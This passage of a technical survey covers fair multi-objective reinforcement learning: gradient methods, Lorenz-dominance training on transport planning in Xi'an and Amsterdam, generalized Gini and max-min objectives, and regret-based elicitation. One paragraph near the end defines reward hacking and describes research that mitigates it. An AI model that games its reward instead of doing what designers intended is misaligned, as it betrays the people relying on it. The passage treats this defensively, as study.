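Reymond and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid with two to nine objectives, running every method 20 times for each number of objectives. With up to four objectives, an evolutionary method was as good or better at avoiding large gaps in the front, but with five or more it did much worse. A third method, which trains a separate policy for each combination of weights, needed too much computation to run beyond five objectives. Michailidis and colleagues adapted Reymond's approach into Lorenz Conditioned Networks, which instead keep runs whose returns are close to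 the Lorenz-undominated ones.

### Steps that improve every return

Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, comes closest to using dominance as the training signal. It starts from an arbitrary policy, and each new solution dominates the last, according to *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021).

With two groups, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of their returns, which point in the directions of steepest increase and whose lengths give the rates. A small step in direction d raises group 1's return if the dot product d·g₁ is positive, which means that the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The method considers all mixtures

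d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1,

and picks the shortest. If the shortest mixture has α strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in α doesn't alter its length, so d·(g₁ − g₂) = 0. The two products d·g₁ and d·g₂ are therefore equal. The squared length of d is αd·g₁ + (1 − α)d·g₂, so both products equal |d|². This is positive unless d is zero, so both returns rise, and they rise at the same rate.

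Solving for α gives the formula in Sener and Koltun (2018), *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*:

α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / |g₁ − g₂|².

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the method follows the shorter gradient alone, and the other return rises at least as fast. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and have lengths of 3 and 1. Then α = 0.1, and both returns rise at a rate of 0.9. A mixture with equal weights would raise them at rates of 4.5 and 0.5.

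The method stops when d = 0. At such a *Pareto-stationary* point, some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, and no direction raises both returns. If neither gradient is zero, the two point in opposite directions, and the shorter one has the larger weight. If g₁ is three times as long as g₂, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

The starting point and the units of measurement determine these weights, which nobody chooses. As long as the steps are small and α stays strictly between 0 and 1, the two returns rise at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. Suppose the front consists of all policies whose two returns add up to 10. Training that starts at (1, 1) then stops at (5, 5), and training that starts at (4, 1) stops at (6.5, 3.5). A group that happens to do better under the initial policy, which is often random, therefore keeps its lead.

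Now suppose the designer counts older people's welfare in half-points, which doubles all their numbers. Pareto dominance ranks the same pairs as before. But the method now raises both groups' returns at equal rates in the new units, so in the old units older people's return rises only half as fast as the other group's. Training from (1, 1) then stops at about (3.7, 6.3) instead of (5, 5). The policy this method produces therefore depends on how many points a year of health is worth, even though the ordering doesn't.

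A learner that has stopped also isn't guaranteed to be on the front. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but Sener and Koltun note that a Pareto-stationary policy may not be Pareto-optimal. According to *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019), the two coincide when every objective is convex (or concave, for returns being maximised). The returns of neural-network policies generally aren't concave.

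Each run produces one policy, so finding a whole front takes many runs. *SPREAD* (2025) points out that starting from many points does not by itself produce diverse solutions. One likely reason is that untrained policies tend to have similar returns, so they end training close together.

Several methods therefore add a way to spread solutions along the front. *Effective Front-Descent Algorithms with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) keeps a list of solutions and also uses directions that improve only some of the objectives. Such directions may still exist at a Pareto-stationary point. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) finds the larger gaps in the current front and fine-tunes the policies around them. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a weighted Chebyshev score, which, like IPRO's rule, depends on the worst entry. It uses the weights only for searching,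 since different weights lead to different parts of the front.

### Measuring a learned front

Two learned fronts may each be better in different places, so researchers need a number to compare them. The most common measure is *hypervolume*, the volume of return space that a set of policies dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. With two groups, this is the total area covered by overlapping rectangles that stretch from the reference point to each policy's returns. With (0, 0) as the reference point, policies A, B and F cover an area of 41, and adding G raises it to 43.

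*Expected utility* is the average score that the set achieves across possible users. For each weighting w, it takes the best weighted sum that the set offers, and then averages over a distribution of weightings:

EU = E[max w·v],

where the maximum is over the return vectors v in the set. If all weightings are equally likely, A, B and F have an expected utility of about 7.21. Adding G changes nothing, because G is never best under a weighted sum.

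A policy can matter much more by one measure than by the other. Removing B reduces the hypervolume from 41 to 26 but lowers expected utility by only about 0.005, because B is best for a narrow range of weightings and by a small margin. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both measures and notes that hypervolume is sensitive to the reference point, while expected utility doesn't need one. But expected utility does need a distribution of weightings, and the choice of reference point or distribution affects which policies count most.

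### Results in 2026

Recent work has moved from collections of separate policies towards a single network that takes the weights as an input. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses this design, with a second network that predicts a separate return for each objective. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) report some of the strongest results, using a method called D³PO.

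D³PO applies the weights later in each update than most methods do. After each action, the learner calculates an *advantage* for every objective, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. Most methods immediately combine the advantages into a weighted sum, so an action that helps one objective and harms another produces a weak signal. Ambadkar and colleagues found that this cancelled 60–65% of the total signal in each update. D³PO first limits how far each objective can change the policy in one update, then applies the weights. It also penalises the network for behaving similarly under different weights. Without this penalty, the network learned only one trade-off in a task with a humanoid robot.

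Ambadkar and colleagues trained every method for 5 million steps on tasks with continuous actions, such as making simulated robots move, and for 2 million steps on tasks with discrete actions. For the continuous tasks, the table compares D³PO with whichever earlier method did best on each measure.

| Task | Objectives | Gain in hypervolume | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 13% | 6% |
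| Hopper | 3 | 29% | 9% |
| Ant | 2 | 146% | 84% |
| Ant | 3 | 238% | 63% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 94% | 51% |
| Building | 9 | 22% | 2% |

The last row shows why hypervolume is hard to interpret when there are many objectives. With nine objectives, a set of policies that is only 2.2% further from the reference point on every objective covers 22% more volume. For the average user, the improvement on this task was slight.

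On the nine-objective task, three of the five earlier methods in the comparison did not finish within the five-day limit. Ambadkar and colleagues left GPI-LS out of the table because it did not complete any task in that time. They also say that the original papers on two of the rival methods understated how much training those methods used, by a factor of six to eight, because they did not count parallel copies of the environment. Equal training budgets make the comparison fair, but they gave those two methods less training than they had in their original papers.

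D³PO still relies on weighted sums, so it can learn only supported policies, not policies like G. Most tests also involve few objectives. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) trains teams of two or three agents on two objectives, task performance and energy use. These objectives conflict, but nobody has a moral claim to either. The transport-planning tests by Michailidis and colleagues are an exception, with up to ten groups of residents as the objectives. Those tests use at most 30,000 training steps.

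## What does training on Lorenz dominance achieve?

Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks every pair that Pareto dominance ranks, and some others, so a learner that uses it should have fewer policies to keep and more comparisons to guide it than one that uses Pareto dominance. Perny and colleagues first applied the ordering to sequences of decisions, in problems whose workings they knew in advance. Michailidis and colleagues later used it to train a neural network by trial and error. The main alternative is to fix a set of rank weights and train on the resulting score, which ranks every pair but requires a choice of weights that Lorenz dominance avoids.

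### Covering a million policies with 146

Either ordering can leave too many undominated policies to list, as the chains of decisions described earlier show. Perny and colleagues therefore compute an *ε-cover*, a smaller set that contains a near match for every undominated policy. A return vector y covers x if

(1 + ε)yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every group i.

With ε = 0.1, for example, (10, 10) covers (11, 4), because raising both of its entries by 10% gives (11, 11).

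Building a cover starts with dividing each group's returns into intervals whose upper end is 1 + ε times the lower end. The intervals form a grid, and two vectors in the same cell differ by at most that factor in every entry, so one policy per cell is enough. For example, when two groups divide a fixed total, a chain of 20 decisions produces more than a million Pareto-optimal vectors. At ε = 0.1, each group's returns fall into 146 intervals. Within each of one group's intervals, we need only the policy that does best for the other group, so 146 policies cover the whole front.

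A cover for generalized Lorenz dominance applies the same rule to running totals. One way to build it is to start with a Pareto cover and delete every policy whose running totals are dominated by another policy's. This works because raising all returns by 10% also raises all running totals by 10%.

The direct way is to put the grid over the running totals from the start. With three groups, returns of up to 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this grid has about 187,000 cells, compared with 941,000 for the Pareto grid. It is smaller because each running total is at least as large as the one before it, which rules out most combinations.

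### Testing a target with a linear program

For each cell, the search must check whether any policy has running totals at least as high as the cell's lower corner. A linear program can search over policies through their expected visit counts, since each group's return is linear in those counts. But the running totals are not linear in the counts, because different policies leave different groups worst off.

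Perny and colleagues get around this with a formula that needs no sorting. The k-th running total is the highest value that

kt − (t's excess over each return below it, added up)

reaches as the threshold t varies. This is a rearrangement of the capped-sum formula from the proof about concave functions. For policy E, which returns (9, 4, 7), and k = 2, a threshold of 7 gives 14 − 3 = 11, the correct running total. A threshold of 6 gives 12 − 2 = 10, which is too low. A badly chosen threshold can only underestimate the running total, so if the program finds any threshold at which the expression reaches the target, the true running total reaches it too.

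The program treats the thresholds and shortfalls as extra unknowns. It requires every running total except the last to reach its target, and maximises the last, which is the sum of all the returns. If that sum also reaches its target, the solution gives a suitable policy, and the search can skip all the other cells this policy covers. The policy may randomise, and if the designer doesn't allow that, the program needs yes-or-no variables, which can make it much slower to solve.

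Perny and colleagues compared the two ways of building a Lorenz cover on random problems with three objectives, 50 states and five actions. At ε = 0.05, the direct search took 5.4 seconds on average, and the method that first approximates the Pareto set took 265.7 seconds. At ε = 0.2, the times were 4.2 and 101.7 seconds. Both methods end with a cover of the same set, so the difference shows how much time the ordering saves. The slower method spent most of its time approximating Pareto-optimal policies, many of which it then discarded.

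They also tried the chain in which the second group loses two points for each point the first gains. With 30 decisions, generalized Lorenz dominance leaves hundreds of millions of return vectors unranked. Four of them cover the rest within 5%, and a single one covers them within 20%. That one policy gives the worse-off group at least five sixths of its best possible return and achieves at least five sixths of the highest possible total. Many people might accept such a compromise, but it depends on treating a loss of up to a sixth as unimportant, and that judgement comes from whoever set the tolerance ε, not from the ordering.

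The method has two limits that matter for training. It requires the exact probabilities with which actions lead to new states, so it can plan in a known environment but can't learn in an unknown one. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of groups. With the same settings as before, the formula gives 187,000 cells for three groups and roughly 100 trillion for ten.

### Lorenz Conditioned Networks

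Michailidis and colleagues avoid both limits by adapting Pareto Conditioned Networks, which learn by imitating stored runs. Their *Lorenz Conditioned Network* (LCN) uses generalized Lorenz dominance to select both new targets and which runs to keep in the store.

The method rescales each group's returns to between 0 and 1 and deletes the stored runs farthest from the nearest Lorenz-undominated run. Like the Pareto version, it penalises runs with close neighbours.

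The network has to imitate a set of undominated runs that keeps changing during training. Michailidis and colleagues also found that some undominated runs were undesirable to imitate. For example, (8, 0) and (3, 4) have running totals, counted from the worst-off group, of (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, so a run that gives one group nothing can stay in the store as an example of fairness.

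They propose two replacements for the nearest undominated run, each of which gives all stored runs the same reference point:

- LCN-Redist takes the run with the highest total and divides that total equally. If that run is (8, 0), the reference point is (4, 4).
- LCN-Mean averages all the undominated runs. For (8, 0) and (3, 4), this gives (5.5, 2).

Both reference points add preferences that the ordering does not contain. A weighted sum ranks (8, 0) above (3, 4) whenever the weight on the worse-off position is less than 4/3 times the weight on the better-off one. Rejecting (8, 0) as unfair therefore rules out those weightings, including the equal weights a utilitarian uses.

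Ranking runs by their distance from the equal division can even contradict the Lorenz ordering. Suppose the store contains (8, 0), (0, 8), (5, 3) and (3, 4). The running totals are (3, 8) for (5, 3) and (3, 7) for (3, 4), so (5, 3) dominates (3, 4). But (3, 4) is only 1 unit from the reference point (4, 4), while (5, 3) is about 1.4 units away. If neither run is crowded, LCN-Redist will delete (5, 3), the better run, before (3, 4).

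Planners can also adjust the method by changing λ, which moves the ordering between running totals and sorted returns. In the tests, raising λ towards 1 produced a wider range of policies and a larger hypervolume, but made returns less equal. Two transport lines with the same starting point, one trained with λ = 0 and the other with λ = 1, ran in a similar direction but had different stations and served different areas.

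### Transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam

Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on maps of two cities. The program builds a transport line by moving from one square of a grid to a neighbouring one. For each group, it earns a reward equal to the additional share of that group's travel demand that the line serves after the move. Each group is a set of neighbourhoods with similar house prices, and the number of groups ranges from two to ten.

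Xi'an has 841 squares and lines of 20 steps. Its travel demand is based on a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. Amsterdam has 1,645 squares and lines of 10 steps. No such data were available for Amsterdam, so the researchers estimated demand from a general formula for how people move around cities.

They compared LCN with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) and with GPI-LS, which trains for one weighting after another. Every method had at most 30,000 training steps, and the results are averages over five runs. Besides hypervolume and expected utility, they measured *Sen welfare*, named after Amartya Sen:

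Sen welfare = total return × (1 − Gini coefficient).

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when every group gets the same amount. The table shows the results for Xi'an, with hypervolume and Sen welfare on normalised scales.

| Groups | Hypervolume: PCN | Hypervolume: LCN | Sen welfare: PCN | Sen welfare: LCN | Gini: PCN | Gini: LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
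| 4 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

LCN had the higher Sen welfare for every number of groups, the higher hypervolume with more than four groups, and the higher expected utility with more than six. GPI-LS did much worse than both, and its running time grew so fast that the researchers stopped testing it at six groups.

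The methods also left planners with very different numbers of policies to choose from. PCN kept fewer than ten policies when there were up to three groups, but more than sixty when there were ten. LCN and LCN-Mean kept fewer than ten however many groups there were. LCN-Redist kept few policies with up to six groups, but with more groups its set grew to nearly the size of PCN's.

### How much the three measures prove

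Sen welfare favours LCN by construction. With the standard formula for the Gini coefficient, Sen welfare for n groups equals the total return minus 1/n times the sum of the gaps between all pairs of groups. For policy B, which returns (12, 7, 3), this is 22 − (5 + 9 + 4)/3 = 16.

Sen welfare can be rewritten as a weighted sum of sorted returns. For three groups, the weights from worst-off to best-off are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, and for ten groups they run from 19 down to 1. Because it uses a single set of rank weights, Sen welfare ranks A, E and B in that order, although generalized Lorenz dominance does not rank them at all. The weights are positive and decrease with each step from worst-off to best-off, so the policy with the highest Sen welfare is always Lorenz-undominated. Michailidis and colleagues write that LCN "is designed to maximize Sen Welfare".

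Hypervolume also rewards balance, though it looks more neutral because PCN aims for the whole Pareto front. When it is measured from zero, a policy that returns (5, 5) covers an area of 25 and one that returns (8, 2) covers 16. A policy that gives any group nothing covers no volume. If the reference point was zero for every group, PCN's score of 0.00 with ten groups means nearly all of its policies left some group with little or nothing.

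Expected utility is the hardest of the three measures for LCN to do well on, because it averages over weightings of named groups, many of which heavily favour one group. LCN's lead on it with more than six groups in Xi'an is therefore the best evidence that the ordering helped the network learn, and did not merely steer it towards outcomes that the measure rewards. The result only partly held in Amsterdam, where LCN again had higher Sen welfare but PCN often had higher expected utility, for example 0.95 against 0.70 with three groups. Hypervolume could not separate the methods there from about five groups on, because it was close to zero for all of them.

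PCN probably collapsed in Xi'an because of the loss of selection pressure described earlier. The search for good settings tried stores of only 50 to 100 runs. With ten groups, a Pareto filter removes almost nothing from a store that small on grounds of quality, whereas generalized Lorenz dominance still separates many good runs from bad ones. Transport lines are not random vectors, but the same effect probably applies to them. A larger store might have helped PCN, but the tests don't show by how much.

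Training was also short, at 30,000 steps. With 20 steps per line, that is enough to try only about 1,500 lines in Xi'an. The original tests of GPI-LS on larger problems used more than 200,000 steps, so its poor results here show mainly that it starts slowly. The comparison between LCN and PCN is fairer because they share a design, but it also measures early progress, and PCN might catch up with more training.

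The reference points had mixed effects. In Xi'an, LCN-Redist had the highest expected utility with more than five groups, and LCN-Mean had the lowest as the number of groups grew. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that LCN-Mean does little to encourage lines for a group that the stored runs rarely serve, because that group's average is near zero. LCN-Redist's equal division always includes every group. In Amsterdam with ten groups, LCN-Redist reached an expected utility of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for plain LCN. So some of the gains with many groups come from a preference for equal returns that the designers added to the ordering.

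### Training on one set of rank weights

A designer willing to choose rank weights can use a much simpler method. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) train on a single generalized Gini function, the weighted sum of sorted returns introduced earlier. The weights are positive, and each is smaller than the one before.

In the policy-gradient version, each update sorts the groups by their current predicted returns, multiplies each group's gradient by a weight based on its position, and adds the results. The worst-off group has the most influence, and if another group falls behind it, that group gets the largest weight instead. The weighted sum gives the learner a definite direction even when generalized Lorenz dominance can't rank the policies before and after the update.

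Siddique and colleagues tested this on three tasks in 2020:

- managing the populations of two species, sea otters and the abalone they eat
- controlling the traffic lights for four roads at one junction
- sharing a data centre's bandwidth among 16 computers

They made fair versions of two or three standard learning algorithms for each task. Every fair version had a higher Gini score than the original and spread the returns more evenly. As expected, the fair versions did worse on the plain average in the species and traffic tasks, though the researchers describe the loss in the traffic task as limited.

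The experiments also show that the same weighting rule can be close to utilitarian in one task and close to max-min in another, which a designer could easily overlook. Each position counts half as much as the next worse-off one. With two species, the worse-off position counts only twice as much as the other. With 16 computers, the worst-off position counts 32,768 times as much as the best-off, and the four worst-off positions together have about 94% of the weight.

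Sorting also means that the best action can depend on past rewards. Siddique and colleagues give an example in their 2026 paper, with rank weights of 0.8 on the lower value and 0.2 on the higher. The program has already collected (10, 0) and can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). It should choose (0, 10), which brings the total to (10, 10) and scores 10, while (5, 5) brings it to (15, 5) and scores 7. If it considered only future rewards, it would choose (5, 5), which scores 5 against 2. The program therefore needs a record of past rewards in the state, like the record of the morning's contact in the two-session health programme.

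### Varying the rank weights

Training for many sets of rank weights can restore the choice of policies that is lost when training for a single set. Do and Usunier prove that it finds every undominated, or *Lorenz-efficient*, policy when a recommender system may randomise its rankings. They also prove that weights that strictly decrease from each position to the next select only Lorenz-efficient policies.

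Randomising matters because a mixture's running totals are never lower than the average of its parts' running totals. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have running totals of (0, 2), but an even mixture of them gives (1, 1), with running totals of (1, 2). So the boundary of the achievable running totals never curves inward. A flat surface can therefore touch it at any undominated point, and the slope of that surface gives the drops between the rank weights.

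Their result covers both users and the items recommended to them. A policy is efficient if no other policy is at least as good for both sides and better for one. They tested their method on music and film data with up to 15,000 users and as many items. It found better trade-offs between users' satisfaction and equal exposure for items than the earlier methods they tried, in one case by giving extra weight to the worst-off quarter of users. They expected this because they had optimised the same measures they used for scoring. The more useful finding is that a comparison with thousands of entries still gives enough signal once the weights are fixed. However, the researchers gave the system estimates of what each user likes, so it did not have to learn by trial and error.

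Siddique and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. They trained one network on many randomly chosen sets of rank weights, so that users can pick the weights after training. They tested three versions on the two-species task, a three-objective resource-gathering game and a seven-product advertising task, with five runs each.

The version that both remembers past rewards and randomises had the highest Gini score in all three tasks, but it was again trained on that score. Its hypervolume in the resource game was 24.4, compared with 17.5 for the best existing method. In the advertising task, which has the most objectives, there was no real difference in hypervolume, since all the methods scored between 10.2 and 10.6 and most methods' results varied by around 2.

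The paper also states that policies which are best under rank weights always belong to the convex coverage set, the set of policies that are best under some weighted sum over named groups. This is true only if the program can randomise. In the five-policy example, rank weights of 4:2:1 put A first. Choosing E 70% of the time and C 30% of the time returns (7.2, 6.4, 6.4), which is better than A's (6, 6, 6) for every group, so either E or C scores higher than A under any weighting of named groups. A program that can randomise should therefore use the mixture, but one that cannot will miss A if it searches only the convex coverage set.

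Neither Siddique and colleagues nor Michailidis and colleagues compared generalized Gini training with LCN. Which is better probably depends on whether randomising is acceptable. A recommender system can show different rankings on different days, so varying the rank weights gives it every Lorenz-efficient option. But a city that builds one transport line cannot average over several, and a policy like E may be a sensible compromise for it even though no set of rank weights puts E alone in first place. A method that filters runs by dominance can keep E.

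## Can one policy, or a few, serve every admissible weighting?

A dominance ordering ranks one policy above another only when all the admissible weightings support that ranking. A designer can also score each policy by its worst result under any admissible weighting. This score ranks every pair of policies and gives a learner something to maximise. Another option is to look for one policy, or a short list, that comes close to the best under every welfare function in a large class.

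### Agreement, worst case and regret

Suppose everyone in the five-policy example agrees that the weights on the three groups add up to 1 and that each should be at least 0.2. The set of admissible weights then has three corners, each with 0.6 on one group and 0.2 on each of the others.

| Policy | 0.6 on group 1 | 0.6 on group 2 | 0.6 on group 3 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
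| A (6, 6, 6) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| B (12, 7, 3) | 9.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| C (3, 12, 5) | 5.2 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| D (5, 6, 6) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| E (9, 4, 7) | 7.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

*Unanimity*, the rule behind the dominance orderings, ranks A above D and leaves the other nine pairs unranked, so the floor of 0.2 adds no rankings to those from Pareto dominance.

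*Max-min* ranks policies by their lowest score under any admissible weighting. A comes first with 6.0.

*Minimax regret* prefers the policy whose largest regret across the admissible weightings is smallest, which is B. A policy's regret under a weighting is the gap between its score and the highest score any available policy gets under that weighting. Checking the corners is enough for regret as well, because the highest available score is the maximum of several linear functions, which makes it convex, and subtracting the policy's own linear score keeps it convex.

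Max-min and minimax regret disagree here because max-min compares the policies' lowest scores, while minimax regret compares how far each policy can fall short of the best one for the same weighting. With 0.6 on group 3, B scores 5.6, the lowest in that column. But no policy scores above 6.8 there, so choosing B loses at most 1.2 points. Choosing A loses 3.2 points if group 1 should have had the most weight.

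A drawback of max-min is that it depends on where each group's scale starts. If group 3 already has 3 points of welfare that no policy affects, and the designer decides to count them, B's worst score rises to 7.4 and A's to only 6.6, so B becomes the choice. Regret stays the same because the extra points cancel out, but its drawback is that it depends on which other policies are available. Suppose a policy that returns (0, 0, 16) is added. Its own largest regret is 6, too large for it to be chosen, but it raises the best score in the group 3 column to 9.6. That increases B's largest regret to 4.0 and leaves E's at 3.2, so E becomes the choice.

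### The worst case as a fixed weighting

When a floor defines the set of admissible weights, max-min is the same as using one fixed set of rank weights, so it still involves a choice of weights even though it considers all the admissible ones.

Let f be the least weight that any of the three groups may have. Every admissible weighting gives f to each group, which contributes f times the total return. The remaining weight, 1 − 3f, can go anywhere, and it lowers the score most when it all goes to the worst-off group. So

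worst-case score = f × total + (1 − 3f) × minimum.

The worst-off group's return therefore has a weight of f + (1 − 3f) = 1 − 2f, and the other two groups' returns have a weight of f each. With these rank weights, (1 − 2f, f, f), the worst-case score is a generalized Gini function like the ones Siddique and colleagues train on.

A scores 6 at every floor f, and B scores 3 + 13f. At f = 0.2, A wins by 6 to 5.6. At f = 0.3, B wins by 6.9 to 6. They tie at f = 3/13, or about 0.231, and no other policy ever comes first. People who would never argue over whether the floor should be 0.23 or 0.24 would get A from the first and B from the second. Robust training thus replaces the choice of weights with a choice of where to set the boundary of the admissible set.

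The boundary also matters under unanimity, but a small change to it only adds or removes a few rankings. At floors below 3/13, unanimity leaves A and B unranked, while max-min picks A. At floors of 5/17 (about 0.294) or higher, B scores highest under every admissible weighting, so all three rules favor B. Minimax regret picks B at every floor, including zero.

Other sets of weightings that treat the groups alike also reduce to rank weights. If no group may have more than half the weight, the worst case gives half to each of the two worst-off groups. Or suppose people agree that three groups should get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but disagree about which group should get which weight. The score is lowest when the largest weight goes to the group with the smallest return, so max-min gives 0.5 to the worst-off group, 0.3 to the next and 0.2 to the best-off. It therefore gives priority to whichever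 group is worst off, even if none of the people who disagreed held that view.

### Training against the least favourable weights

Standard algorithms can't train on max-min directly because it is not linear. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by searching over weights. It covers the case with no floor, where the aim is to maximise the return of the worst-off group.

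For any weighting w, let L(w) be the highest weighted sum of the groups' returns that any policy can achieve. Finding L(w) is ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. No policy can give every group a return above L(w), because a weighted average of the returns is never below the lowest of them. The lowest value of L(w) over all weightings is therefore an upper limit on the max-min return. If the program may randomise, it can reach this limit. L is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest value.

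In the five-policy example, L(w) is lowest when the weights are (0, 0.2, 0.8). With those weights, C and E both score 6.4, A and D score 6, and B scores 3.8. The earlier mixture of 70% E and 30% C returns (7.2, 6.4, 6.4), so the worst-off group gets exactly 6.4.

Finding these weights does not by itself produce the right policy. Training a program on them does not favour the mixture over C or E alone, since all three score 6.4. But C gives its worst-off group only 3 and E only 4, while A gives everyone 6. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that can choose (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at each step. The least favourable weights are equal, so the first two choices tie, but always making either of them leaves one objective with nothing.

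Their solution is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. With the bonus, the best policy under given weights is unique. It picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ sets the size of the bonus. In their example the three choices score 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the first two each have probability

1 / (2 + e^(−1/(2τ))).

At τ = 0.1 this is 49.8%, very close to the even split that max-min requires. The search can also produce uneven splits. In the five-policy example, it can shift the weights slightly so that E scores a little higher than C and the program picks E more often.

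The learning algorithm needs no model of the environment. It alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy under the current weights, using a standard method that includes the entropy bonus.
2. Make copies of the learner, train each one briefly on slightly different weights, and fit a straight line to the resulting scores. The line estimates which change in the weights lowers L fastest, and the algorithm changes the weights in that direction.

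In a test with four objectives, a good estimate required about 20 copies. The test simulated a road junction where more cars came from the north and south, and each objective was to reduce waiting on one of the roads. The penalty for the worst-served road was 2,397 after training on the plain average, 1,837 with an earlier method that takes the minimum at every update, and 1,455 with the max-min method. The learned weights were 0.43 for the north, 0.30 for the south, 0.15 for the east and 0.12 for the west. These weights reflect how hard it was to serve each road, not anyone's judgment that drivers from the north matter more than three times as much as drivers from the west.

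In the other main test, a program tries to collect one item of one type and three of another from a maze. It collected 0.96 and 2.88 on average when trained with the method, and 0.76 and 2.56 when trained on the average reward. A single policy can collect everything in this maze, so the objectives don't conflict. The result shows that the program learned better with the method, but it doesn't show that the method resolved a trade-off.

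The search works only if the program may randomise. Otherwise the max-min choice is A, an unsupported policy, so no search over weights will find it.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the general theory. The two steps can be swapped, so that the weights come first and the policy second, for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, including sets of weightings with a floor or a cap. If the set has finitely many corners and the designer knows how the environment works, a linear program finds the best policy.

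Max-min policies also have two problems. First, they may waste welfare. A max-min policy may produce (1, 1) when (1, 2) is possible, since both have the same minimum. No other policy can be better for every group, but one may be better for some and worse for none. A floor above zero on each group's weight removes this problem, because the worst-case score then includes total welfare, which any Pareto improvement raises. Second, the best max-min policy can depend on the starting state, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning one policy is best from every starting state. A max-min policy may accept a risk in one state because it offsets a risk in another, but there is no reason to accept it if the program starts where it will never face the other risk.

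More recent work has applied the idea to *reward hacking*, where a program scores well on its reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst weights on features such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles in a traffic simulation, and on three other features in a simulated pandemic. For small problems, it calculates the worst weights for the current policy with an exact formula instead of estimating a slope, then improves the policy and repeats. This process converges to a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best policy overall. Researchers have also trained language models against adversarial weights.

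### Which questions about the weights need an answer

Minimax regret came into this field as a way to avoid asking people for exact rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that a user can give only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. They choose the policy whose maximum regret is smallest across all rewards within those limits. If that regret is δ, no other policy can be more than δ better for any rewards within the limits.

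The method finds this policy by building up a list of objections, each made up of a possible reward function and the best policy for it. It finds the policy with the least regret against the current list, then looks for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. If that regret is greater than the policy's regret against the list, the method adds the new objection and repeats the process. It usually needs few rounds, but finding the worst objection is slow, and the exact version works only for small problems. A faster approximation kept the average error well under 10%.

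The more useful result is a method for choosing what to ask the user next. The user says whether a particular reward is at least some value, which halves the range of values that reward could have. To choose the reward, Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or the alternative that could outperform it by the most, collects that reward. They then ask about the reward with the highest result. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges still added up to 68% of their original length at that point, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards made no difference to which policy was best.

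In a second test, the program divided computing resources between two servers, a problem with 900 combinations of state and action. With regret-based questions, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations. Questions based on the max-min policy covered 68% and led to worse policies. Except early on, the regret-based questions even produced policies with a better worst case.

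This suggests that a group arguing over weights may need to agree on much less than it thinks. In the five-policy example, agreeing on a floor of 0.3 is enough to make B the best policy, even though each weight could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. But the simulated user answered every question from one true reward function. If two groups answer the same question differently, the range doesn't shrink, and groups have the most reason to contest the answers that most affect which policy is chosen.

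People can also narrow the set by comparing outcomes, as the oil prospector did. *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support* (Karsu, Morton and Argyris, 2017) applies this to generalized Lorenz dominance, using a planner's choices between a few distributions to rule out welfare functions.

The implications of a planner's answer depend on which welfare functions are in the set. Suppose a planner prefers (2, 7, 8) to (3, 4, 8). If welfare is a sum of separate terms, one for each person, the third person's 8 cancels out, so the planner must also prefer (2, 7, 1) to (3, 4, 1). But the preference reverses with rank weights of 2, 1 and 0, from worst off to best off, because the scores are 11 and 10 for the first pair and 4 and 5 for the second. Concave sums and rank weights give the same ordering before the planner answers any questions, as in the account of Lorenz dominance,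 but they can lead to different conclusions afterwards.

### One policy for every symmetric welfare function

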